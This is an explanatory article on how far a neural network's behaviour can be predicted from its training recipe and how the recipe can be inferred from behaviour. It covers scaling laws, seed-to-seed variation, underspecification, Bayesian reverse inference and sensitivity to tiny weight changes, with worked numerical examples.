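# Predicting a learning system's behaviour from its training, and inferring its training from its behaviour

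## What counts as predicting behaviour from training, and the reverse

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data. Their developers choose a training method, run it, and then test the system to find out what it does. Forward inference means predicting a trained system's behaviour from how its developers trained it, and reverse inference means using its behaviour to infer how they trained it.

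Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, so developers would like to predict a system's behaviour before paying to train it. Outsiders often have to infer the training from the finished system's behaviour, because many companies disclose little about their data and methods.

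### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons and joined by connections that each have a numerical strength, called a weight. An input such as an image enters the first layer as a list of numbers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes the result to the next, and the last layer produces the output. Changing the weights changes the output, and training searches for weights that give good outputs.

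It starts from random weights. A formula called the loss measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones. The training program works out the gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a small step the opposite way. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write a basic version of the step as

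θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ is the list of weights, t counts the steps, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Take a network with a single weight w and the loss (w − 3)². At w = 0 the gradient is −6, so with η = 0.1 the first step moves w to 0.6. The second moves it to 1.08, and further steps bring it closer and closer to 3. Training a large language model follows the same procedure with billions of weights, usually using a small batch of examples at each step.

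Language models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is about 0.69 if that probability was one half and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Pretraining produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes is generally not yet suited to specific applications.

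Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller dataset. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate given answers; the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes the usual data as curated pairs of instructions and responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, people or an automatic check score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It can require little data; the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a stronger model.

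The recipe is everything the developer fixes before training starts: the architecture (how many layers there are and how they connect), the data, the objective, the optimiser that updates the weights, and settings such as the learning rate. The recipe leaves some things to chance. For example, it may specify the bell curve from which the initial weights are drawn, but not the values themselves. A number called the seed determines those values and the order of the training examples. Each execution of the recipe is called a run and produces one trained model. Ten runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce ten models, which may or may not behave alike. A claim about a recipe is therefore a claim about the population of models it could produce, and an experimenter who trains one model has only a single sample from that population.

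In one sense forward inference is always possible, because anyone with the recipe, the seed and enough computing power can run the training and observe the result. Differences in arithmetic between machines may change it slightly. Simon and colleagues emphasise that researchers can record every weight and gradient, so the obstacle to a theory is the complexity of the process rather than hidden equations. But running the recipe is observation rather than prediction, and a useful prediction has to come earlier than the run or take less computation.

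### The grain of a prediction

Predictions also differ in grain, meaning how much detail they specify. The finest-grained prediction specifies the exact output, such as the exact wording of a reply to a given prompt. A reply of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can take about 10^470 forms, and the prediction must single out one of them. Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently twice.

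A coarser prediction gives the rate of a trait such as flattery. This can mean the share of one model's replies that contain flattery or the share of a training recipe's runs that produce a flattering model, and the two are easy to confuse. If half of all runs produce a model that always flatters and half produce one that never does, the average rate over all replies is 50%, but each model's own rate is either 100% or 0%. A prediction of the average loss over a large test set is coarser still, because it reduces the behaviour on millions of tokens to one number.

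A method that predicts a system's overall behaviour may not predict it in detail. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly. They may fail on the same 100 questions, or on two sets of 100 with no overlap, in which case one model is right and the other wrong on 200 questions. A forecast of "90% correct" would be perfect for both models, but a user could not tell from it which answers to trust.

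Simon and colleagues see a theory of deep learning emerging that would predict "coarse aggregate statistics", much as statistical mechanics describes the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They are arguing for a research programme, and they grant that theory still plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning. Even as advocates, they do not list single outputs among the things they expect the theory to predict.

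One general reason for doubt about fine-grained prediction comes from chaos. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) names three marks of a chaotic system: it is deterministic, so that the same starting state always leads to the same history; it is nonlinear, so that effects need not be proportional to causes; and it depends sensitively on its starting state. The usual strong form of the last condition is that tiny differences grow exponentially. If d(0) is the initial difference between two almost identical states, then the difference at time t is roughly

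d(t) ≈ d(0) · e^(λt)

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which nearby paths separate. With λ = 1, a difference grows about 2.7-fold in each unit of time and about 22,000-fold in ten. With a negative λ, the paths draw together. In a bounded system the growth eventually stops, because two states can only get so far apart. By then a forecast from a slightly wrong starting state may be worthless, so chaos limits prediction even though the system is deterministic. How soon the forecast fails depends on λ and the size of the initial error.

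### What the training data leaves open

The inputs a forecast has to cover matter, whatever its level of detail. They may resemble the training inputs (in-distribution) or differ from them (out-of-distribution). Behaviour on out-of-distribution inputs is hard to predict even for a forecaster who has read every training example.

A network could be trained to sort objects into two classes from 100 examples, of which fifty are red circles labelled 1 and fifty are blue squares labelled 2. A rule based on colour fits all 100 examples, and so does a rule based on shape. No test on further red circles and blue squares can separate the two rules. They disagree on a blue circle, which the colour rule labels 2 and the shape rule labels 1, and nothing in the data favours either answer. A million more examples of the old kind would not help, but a few labelled blue circles in the training set would.

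Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran this experiment in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. They trained networks on simple drawn objects whose colour, shape, scale and orientation all pointed to the same one of three labels, then tested them on objects whose cues disagreed. Networks of three quite different architectures relied on colour. Their accuracy was close to 100% when scored on colour, and two of the three architectures scored 33.3% on every other cue, which is chance level for three classes. The results varied little across ten random initialisations.

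So the data left the choice open, but the architecture and learning rule favoured one option. Scimeca and colleagues trace this preference to simplicity, because rules with a short description occupy far more of the space of possible weights and training is therefore more likely to find one. A forecaster who knew of this preference could have predicted that the networks would use colour. On the second dataset, photographs of faces, the networks favoured ethnicity over gender and gender over age. None of these cues accounted for their full accuracy, and the experimenters suspect that the networks also used a cue nobody had labelled, so outside a toy world a forecaster may not have a full list of candidate rules.

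Networks trained on the same task do not always learn the same rule. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small networks to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also properly nested, so a network could succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. On strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers in the wrong order, some networks followed the counting rule, others followed the nesting rule, and a small group used only the first bracket.

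These 270 networks came from 15 runs of each of 18 combinations of settings. The number of layers and weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training, most strongly influenced the outcome. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the settings and the seed. The experiment therefore shows that networks can fit the data almost perfectly and still learn different rules, but it only hints at how much the rule varies when the settings are held fixed.

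Richer training data can make it clearer which cue a model will learn, even when both cues remain equally reliable. In experiments from *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), models were trained on tasks with abstract rules, but particular tokens always filled particular roles, so memorising the tokens worked as well as learning the rule. When the test reversed those roles, models with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, while models with larger vocabularies passed, although the token cue had been just as reliable in their training. Presumably memorising gets harder with more tokens, while learning the rule does not.

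Researchers call a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes this from a more familiar problem, in which good test scores conflict with good behaviour in use. If that conflict were the only problem, two models from the same pipeline should show the same defects, as the networks that relied on colour did. When a pipeline is underspecified, the defects can differ between models, and arbitrary choices such as the seed determine which ones appear. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* that in-distribution performance cannot be used to choose the finished model that will do best out of distribution without further assumptions.

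### From behaviour back to the recipe

Reverse inference means working out from an observed trait which training recipe produced it. The tool for this is Bayes' rule, which is handiest in its odds form. Arbital's *Bayes' rule* states that the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The prior odds are how strongly we favoured recipe A over recipe B before seeing the trait. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under A divided by its probability under B.

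As an invented example, suppose A and B are the only candidate training procedures and are equally likely. A produces flattering models in 80% of its runs, and B in 60%. If the model flatters, the likelihood ratio is 80/60, or 4 to 3, so the probability of A rises from 50% to 4/7, about 57%. Now suppose the model also has an odd habit of phrasing that appears in 40% of A's runs and 1% of B's. Starting again from even odds, this habit alone gives a likelihood ratio of 40 to 1 and raises the probability of A to about 98%.

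| Observation | Share of A's runs | Share of B's runs | Likelihood ratio | Probability of A, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery present | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 57% |
| Flattery absent | 20% | 40% | 0.50 | 33% |
| Marker present | 40% | 1% | 40 | 98% |
| Marker absent | 60% | 99% | 0.61 | 38% |

A trait can easily support forward inference without supporting reverse inference, or the reverse. Someone who knows that the recipe is A can predict flattery and be right four times in five, yet seeing flattery hardly helps anyone recognise A. A forecast that A's next run will show the marker would be wrong more often than right, but if the marker does appear, the recipe is almost certainly A. Forward inference needs a trait that is common under the known recipe, whereas reverse inference needs one that is much rarer under the alternatives than under that recipe.

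Even with a good marker, the inference depends on the starting odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* gives the example of a doctor, who should consider how common each disorder is among similar patients before interpreting a test result. If only one model in a hundred comes from recipe A and the rest from B, the same marker raises the probability of A from 1% to about 29%, so B remains the better guess.

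Weak evidence can add up if the pieces are independent. If an investigator had ten models from ten separate runs of the same unknown recipe, and all ten flattered, the investigator could multiply together ten ratios of 4 to 3, which would raise the probability of A to about 95%. Ten flattering replies from one model make it more certain that this model flatters, but they still amount to a single observation about the recipe.

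The calculation also depends on the list of candidates being complete. If there were a recipe C that nobody had thought of, as likely beforehand as A or B and with the marker in 40% of its runs, the probability of A would drop from 98% to 49%.

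## Many training runs from one recipe

Rerunning a recipe with a new seed, or scaling it up to a larger network and more data, produces different weights. Some measurements, most clearly the loss, hardly change from seed to seed and change smoothly with size, so researchers can forecast them before training starts.

### Scaling laws for the loss

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small training runs and then use to forecast the loss of a larger one. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), an influential early study, the loss depends on compute, the amount of arithmetic that goes into training:

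L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.054

Here C is the compute, spent as efficiently as possible, and C₀ is a fitted constant. Increasing the compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.054), or about 0.88, whatever the starting point.

Taken literally, the formula brings the loss down to zero in the end. That cannot be right, because nobody can predict every next word of a text with certainty. Many later laws therefore add a floor c, called the irreducible loss:

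L(C) = a · C^(−b) + c

A survey of published exponents in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) finds values near 0.05 in nearly all fits without a floor, and gives about 0.154 for the part of the loss above the floor. As an invented example, suppose a small run ends with a loss of 4.00 and the floor is 2.00. The two formulas then give these forecasts:

| Compute, relative to the small run | No floor, exponent 0.054 | Floor of 2.00, exponent 0.154 |
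|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 3.53 | 3.40 |
| 100 | 3.12 | 2.98 |
| 10,000 | 2.43 | 2.48 |
| 100,000,000 | 1.48 | 2.12 |

Up to 10,000 times the compute, the forecasts stay within about 0.15 of each other, and a researcher with slightly noisy data might struggle to choose between them. At 100 million times, one forecast has fallen below the floor. The 2020 study identified a point, far beyond the sizes it covered, where two of its equations contradict each other, and predicted that its forecasts would break down before that point.

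The most famous forecast of this type appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a scaling law with a floor on the loss to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 but with at most 1/10,000 of the compute. It made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any partial results, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training set. Outsiders cannot repeat the forecast because the company withheld the model's size, training compute and data.

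OpenAI also forecast a skill, the rate at which GPT-4 would solve the Python problems in a test called HumanEval. The formula was again a power law, this time for the average logarithm of the pass rate:

−E[log(pass rate)] = α · C^(−k)

The researchers left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, based on smaller models' results. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group, the one they charted, and almost as good for the others, except the easiest, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. They noted that performance on an individual problem sometimes gets worse with scale, so the law describes the average over a group and does not determine which problems the model will solve.

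These laws also hold only for well-tuned runs. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million weights and checked them on models of up to 268 million. They used a form that separates the number of weights, p, from the amount of data, d:

L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Compute is roughly proportional to p times d. If a developer splits a compute budget optimally between the two, the loss above the floor ε falls as compute to the power −ικ/(ι + κ). For example, exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 combine to about 0.154. To find the law, the researchers had to try many combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, at each size and keep the best runs. With 4 combinations per size they saw no law, and with 16 they could not fit one reliably. With 64 the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to get an accurate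 one. A run with poorly chosen settings can end up well above the curve, even with the same architecture and data.

Even the careful fits extrapolated well only over about a tenfold increase in size. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit on independent samples of runs and extended the curves much further, the curves diverged, mainly because each sample gave a different estimate of the floor. This uncertainty about the floor affected a comparison between pre-norm and post-norm, two designs which place a network's normalisation layers differently. Pre-norm did better across the sizes they tested. The fitted curves showed post-norm eventually overtaking it if each design had its own floor, but pre-norm staying ahead if the two shared one.

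### From the loss to particular skills

Users rarely care about the loss itself and want to know whether a model can answer science questions or write working code. Forecasts of performance on tests of such abilities, which researchers call downstream tasks, are much less reliable than forecasts of loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too noisily, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. Sudden jumps are especially hard to forecast because the small models' results all fall on the flat part of the curve before the jump.

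Small details of the set-up could change the results. On the CommonsenseQA test, one group's models had scores that rose and fell with scale, while another group's improved steadily, although both groups had trained on some of the same text collections. The groups differed in details such as architecture, question format and the number of answer choices. On another test, which of two training collections was better depended on whether the researchers measured the loss on web text or on computer code.

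*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Models of several sizes, trained with several strategies for expanding the data, all fell on a single curve from loss to downstream performance. The paper measured performance as either an average over five tasks or the loss on the correct answer, both of which hide much of the irregularity of single tasks. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026), however, cites earlier evidence that models with nearly the same loss can differ substantially on downstream tasks.

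Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure a skill. If a model's probability for the right answer to a two-choice question rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its loss on that answer only drops from 0.71 to 0.67, but its score on the question goes from 0 to 1. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026), accuracy on individual tasks varied considerably between checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different points in training), especially for small models. A measure based on loss gave smoother trends.

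Lourie and colleagues (2026) argue that models with equal loss have similar skills if they were pretrained on the same data, and their experiments showed this on several simple tasks. They say the correspondence breaks when the data changes. A developer can therefore rely on loss much more safely when comparing two architectures than when comparing two datasets.

### Fifty runs of the Pythia models

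Scaling studies usually train one model at each size, or keep only the best of several, so they give little information about how much ordinary reruns differ. To measure this, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended Pythia, a family of open language models. At each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, they trained nine new models, each with a different seed, for a total of 45 new runs, or 50 with the originals. Each new seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. All the runs used the Pile text collection and lasted 143,000 steps.

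Most of the runs developed similarly. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, and models of every size began to give non-random answers at around step 1,000. The researchers also trained simple classifiers to extract grammatical and other linguistic information from the models' internal states. The amount the classifiers could extract changed over training in nearly the same way at every size, with an average correlation of 0.99 between sizes.

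The individual answers agreed less well. van der Wal and colleagues compared them with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

From about step 10,000 to the end of training, agreement between seeds (κ) was about 0.5. If chance agreement on four-choice questions is 25%, two models gave the same answer to about 62.5% of the questions. κ had been higher, about 0.7, near step 1,000, and the researchers suspect that the models were all choosing the same wrong default answer at that stage.

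Two runs clearly failed to follow the pattern. Seeds 3 and 4 at the largest size, 410 million weights, had sudden spikes in loss and drops in accuracy. The researchers looked for warning signs by summarising each checkpoint with statistics of its weights and sorting the checkpoints into five states. The healthy runs passed through the states in order, while the two outliers went back to earlier states. The outliers left the normal path long before their scores fell, but predicting the final accuracy reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, by which point most of the training budget is spent. The fit also rests on only ten runs at that size, two of them extreme.

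A larger test of early warning had a similar result. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 682 real training runs and gave forecasters the recipe and the first 20% of each curve. A score of 0 meant a forecast was no better than repeating the last value, and 1 meant it was perfect. On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program 0.62. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13, respectively. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

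The same study also tested forward inference more directly. The researchers trained pairs of runs that differed in one code change, which took effect only after the first 20% of training, so the early curves could not show which run would do better. Two leading language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, read a description of the change and ranked all 36 pairs correctly. Picking whichever run was ahead at the 20% mark was correct for 46% of the pairs. Knowing the recipe can therefore be enough to predict which of two runs will do better, even when nobody can foresee an accidental failure.

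### How far apart the predictions are

Multiple-choice answers give a rough picture of a model, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared these full distributions, using five of the PolyPythias seeds at each size. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two models with next-token distributions p and q after the same opening text, it is

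KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) · log [p(s) / q(s)]

where the sum runs over all tokens s in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and grows as q gives less probability to tokens that p considers likely. Suppose that only two tokens are possible, and that one model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 while another gives 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence of the first from the second is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4), which is about 0.23. Both models favour the same token, so a comparison of their top choices would miss this difference. The researchers averaged the divergence over pairs of seeds and over 4,662 positions in held-out text.

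The average did not simply shrink as training went on. It went through four phases:

| Phase | Training steps | Divergence between seeds | What the models are doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 to about 16 | Almost unchanged | Giving all tokens roughly equal probability |
| Sharp convergence | 16 to 256 | Falls quickly | Learning how common each token is, regardless of context |
| Sharp divergence | 256 to 2,000 | Rises quickly | Starting to use the context |
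| Slow reconvergence | From 2,000 | Falls slowly in larger models | Settling on more stable predictions |

The third phase is surprising because the models' predictions moved further from one another even though every model's loss was still falling, meaning that each was getting closer to the real distribution of text. At step 256, every model predicted roughly the overall word frequencies whatever the context, so their predictions nearly matched. Once the models began to use the preceding words, they could make many partial improvements, and these differed from seed to seed.

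The seeds reconverged faster in the larger models. The smallest models hardly reconverged, and ended training about as far apart as they had started. The trend towards agreement was visible in the largest group even though it included seed 3, one of the two outlier runs at 410 million weights.

How closely the models agreed also depended on the word. They agreed well on frequent tokens throughout the later phases, but on rare tokens they finished further apart than they had been before training. Function words such as "the" and "of" converged better than nouns, verbs and adjectives. Because running text contains so many function words, an average over it can suggest close agreement even when the models disagree about the words that carry most of the content. Fehlauer and colleagues used only a small sample of English text, though they saw broadly similar phases in a test of grammatical judgement.

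### Similar organisation from different parts

Two models can also divide up their work in similar ways without matching component by component. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, examined four seeds of a tiny two-layer model with 3 million weights. Each layer had eight attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers measured how changes in a head's weights would affect the prediction of each token, then drew a map that put tokens close together if the heads responded to them in similar ways.

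The four maps looked very similar, with word beginnings, word endings, numbers and spaces in corresponding regions, and they developed in a similar order during training. All four models also formed an induction circuit, a group of heads that detects repeated sequences. If "the cat" has appeared earlier in a text, the circuit raises the probability of "cat" after the next "the". But the heads that made up this circuit differed between seeds.

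So a forecaster who knew the architecture and the data could have predicted that some heads would form an induction circuit, but not which ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that the overall organisation may be a universal consequence of the architecture and data. Their evidence for such a broad claim is weak, because it comes from four copies of one very small model and their mapping method can distort distances.

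### Skills that only some runs learn

In all these comparisons the seeds differed by degrees, but on some tasks they split into separate groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each network size. At many sizes the scores formed two clusters, one of runs that could add the longer numbers and one of runs that mostly could not.

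Such a split can make steady progress look like a sudden breakthrough. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 0%, and the share of successful runs grows from 30% at one model size to 60% at the next. The average score then rises from 27% to 54%. A developer who trains one model at each size may well see 0% followed by 90%, and might conclude that a model needs the larger size to learn the skill. Another developer using different seeds could see 90% at both sizes.

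In the addition experiments, the share of successful runs grew gradually over most of the range, but there was a threshold at the bottom. Networks with a single layer never learned to add numbers longer than those they had trained on, despite perfect accuracy on the trained lengths. The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one based on the loss, so the strict scoring had not created them.

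In their grammar experiment, the runs split into two groups, and both learned something systematic. Small language models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". The training questions fitted both the English rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb, and a word-order shortcut, which moves the first auxiliary. The two rules produce different questions from a sentence like "The unicorn that can swim does move", where the first auxiliary is not the main one. The researchers trained models from 80 random seeds per set-up and varied how many of the other training sentences favoured the English rule. When 10% did, some seeds scored near 0% on the unfamiliar sentences and others between 80% and 100%. Even at 100%, some runs learned the shortcut.

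McCoy, Min and Linzen had described a similar spread in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an earlier language model, on the same data with different seeds. The copies scored nearly the same on the standard test but very differently on a diagnostic test of whether they had learned compositional rules, which concern how the arrangement of words determines a sentence's meaning. The following year, D'Amour and colleagues' work on underspecification used stress tests, sets of examples that probe one weakness, to expose such differences. Since the standard test doesn't show which copies are better, the developer has to decide which behaviour matters and test each model for it.

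### Whether larger models remove the variation

Runs may differ this much only because the models are small, and with enough size every run might arrive at the same behaviour. Several results support this. The larger Pythia models came closer together in their predictions. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues also found that the larger of two models was more consistent. They took pretrained Qwen2.5 models, randomised the last attention layer and the output layer, and trained them further on news text mixed with multiple-choice exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, the 80 copies of the model with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups. Some never learned to answer in the required format and scored near 0%, while the others scored about 25%, the level of guessing, or higher. All 80 copies of the model with 1.5 billion weights scored about 25% or higher.

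Larger models are also easier to tune. In 2026 experiments by Lourie and colleagues, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss at 4 million weights, and 28.1% did at 134 million. This helps show how much a developer's choices affect the loss, but it is little evidence about whether two seeds with the same settings learn the same rule.

To explain the Qwen result, Zhao and colleagues propose that a small model lacks the capacity to learn every skill in its training data, so the skills compete, and the seed influences which ones it learns. More capacity and more practice both reduce this competition. The smaller model, for example, became consistent once exam questions made up more than 20% of its training mix. The experiment probably understates the variation between full training runs, because the 80 copies shared nearly all of their pretrained weights.

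In the grammar experiment, size had the opposite effect. Networks with three layers formed a single cluster at around 70% accuracy, because they applied neither rule consistently. Most of those with six layers scored 100%, and some scored 0%. The extra layers let each network follow a rule consistently, but the training questions still fitted both rules, and the seed still influenced which one a network learned. Extra capacity can help a network learn a pattern that is clear in the data, but it does not by itself determine which rule the network learns when the data fits more than one. A larger network might, however, have a stronger built-in preference for one of the rules.

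The evidence from realistic pretraining is mixed as well. The only two outliers in PolyPythias were at its largest size, which is tiny by current standards. Zhao and colleagues also cite Madaan and colleagues (2024) as evidence that behaviour on unfamiliar inputs can vary widely between runs of larger models. Madaan and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights from ten different seeds but, as van der Wal and colleagues note, have not released the intermediate checkpoints.

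It is also possible that larger models still vary between runs, but on different skills. A model ten times larger may learn 40-digit addition on every run, while a harder skill that no smaller model learned appears in half of them. Checking this is expensive for the biggest systems, because each additional seed requires another full training run.

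## A network retrained with one weight changed

Runs with different seeds start from entirely different weights, so they may end up as different models for that reason alone. A stricter test changes a single weight slightly and keeps everything else the same, including the seed. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *The Butterfly Effect*, mainly on a version of the image-recognition network ResNet-20 with about a million weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A standard run lasted 25,000 steps and reached about 89% accuracy on new images.

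### The procedure

Each experiment had five steps:

1. Train a network for t steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Change the weights of one copy slightly.
4. Train both copies to the end with identical noise, meaning the same batches in the same order, the same random alterations to the images, and arithmetic that always rounds the same way.
5. Compare the finished networks.

Kwok and colleagues varied t, starting from zero, when the network still has its random initial weights. They also varied the size and direction of the change. Some changes followed the gradient of one extra batch, a direction training might have taken anyway, and others were in random directions. A 1% perturbation has about a hundredth of the overall length of the initial weights.

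The design comes from a 2020 experiment by Frankle and colleagues, who gave the two copies different noise. According to *Model Merging* (2026), they found that standard vision networks become stable to this noise early in training. But different noise adds new differences at every step, so nobody can tell how much of the final gap comes from the noise and how much from training amplifying earlier differences. With identical noise, the finished network depends only on its state at step t. Kwok and colleagues confirmed that two unperturbed copies finished exactly alike, so any gap between perturbed copies must have grown from the one change. Ordinary reruns also differ in their noise, so they should diverge at least as much.

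### Ways to compare two networks

The simplest measure of the difference between the two networks is the distance between their lists of weights. This distance is of little use on its own, because two networks can have very different weights and still compute the same function.

A second measure, the loss barrier, uses the networks on the straight line between the two. The network halfway along, for example, has weights that are the averages of the two endpoints' weights. If θ and θ′ are the finished weights and L is the loss on the training data, the barrier is

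B = max over α from 0 to 1 of [ L(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1 − α)L(θ′) ]

Suppose the two networks have losses of 0.10 and 0.14, and the network halfway between them has a loss of 1.52. That is 1.40 above the endpoints' average of 0.12. If no other point on the line exceeds its own weighted average of the two endpoint losses by more, the barrier is 1.40. When the barrier is near zero, researchers say the two networks lie in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. Developers can then average the networks' weights without losing much performance.

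Two networks can behave identically even when the barrier between them is high. For example, a network might multiply its input x by two weights, u and v, and be meant to return x unchanged, with the loss (uv − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give the correct output for every input, so their loss is zero. Halfway between them, both weights are zero and the network always returns zero, so the loss there is 1 and the barrier is 1.

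Larger networks have a similar ambiguity, because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs. Kwok and colleagues therefore used an algorithm to reorder one network's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible, then measured the barrier again.

They compared the networks' internal representations using a measure called Angular CKA. They showed both networks the same 1,000 inputs and recorded the activity in the last block of layers. For each network, the method calculates how similar the activity is for every pair of inputs, then compares the two networks' patterns of similarity. The result is an angle, which is zero if the patterns match perfectly and 90 degrees if they are unrelated. The order of the neurons does not affect the result, because the method compares the responses to different inputs rather than matching individual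 neurons.

### Early changes and late changes

Changing a single weight at the start of training produced a barrier between the trained ResNet-20 networks. The change was smaller than the rounding differences that ordinary hardware introduces.

The sensitivity faded quickly. After 0.5% of training, or 125 steps, the same perturbations caused much smaller barriers. After half of training, only very large perturbations, of around 10%, still caused a barrier. Kwok and colleagues describe a brief chaotic phase followed by a stable one, although stability kept increasing throughout training. At the start, both gradient-based and random changes caused high barriers, but later the direction of the change mattered more.

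Reordering the neurons did not lower the barriers, and networks with higher barriers also had less similar representations. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies had learned different functions rather than the same function with its neurons shuffled. Their algorithm may have missed a better ordering, though, and *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that other changes to the weights, such as certain rotations, can also preserve a network's function. The example with u and v has only one hidden neuron, so no reordering could remove its barrier. The representation measure is useful here because it ignores rotations as well as reorderings.

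*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related experiment in which larger random perturbations during training raised the barrier between the final networks. The strongest directions in the networks' weight matrices stopped matching at the same time.

The training recipe also affects how sensitive a network is. A longer warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises gradually, made ResNets more stable, and so did making them wider with fewer layers. The Adam optimiser made them less stable. Combining the longer warm-up with the wider network still did not remove the barriers caused by changes made at the very start. The effects of batch size and weight decay are unclear because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other.

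### Pretrained networks

Pretrained networks were far more stable during fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50, a larger image network, on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from a late checkpoint, perturbations of up to 1% produced barriers that rounded to zero.

But longer pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. Kwok and colleagues took checkpoints of MultiBERT, a set of BERT models, from pretraining steps 20,000, 200,000 and 2,000,000 and fine-tuned them on five language tasks. On two of these, which involve judging whether one text answers or follows from another, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, also became less stable with longer pretraining when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. They suspect that long pretraining can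 fit a model too closely to its original data, but they did not test this explanation. Each fine-tuning result averages only two runs.

### Whether the answers change

Kwok and colleagues measured divergence in weights and representations, but they did not report how often two copies gave different answers. They also averaged the outputs of pairs of copies. In the ResNet-20 experiments, the averaged outputs were more accurate for pairs with less similar representations, which is indirect evidence that the copies made different mistakes.

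In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) had already measured changes in the answers. They trained a 14-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 repeatedly, each time changing one initial weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. Pairs of finished networks disagreed on 10.6% of the test images, almost the same as the 10.7% for networks with entirely different initial weights. Yet accuracy was about 90%, with a standard deviation of only 0.21 percentage points.

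In one pair of networks, the gap in accuracy was 0.18 points after the first pass through the data, 10.42 points after the third, and about 0.1 points by the end. Even when two networks reach similar average accuracy, they generally still differ in their individual answers.

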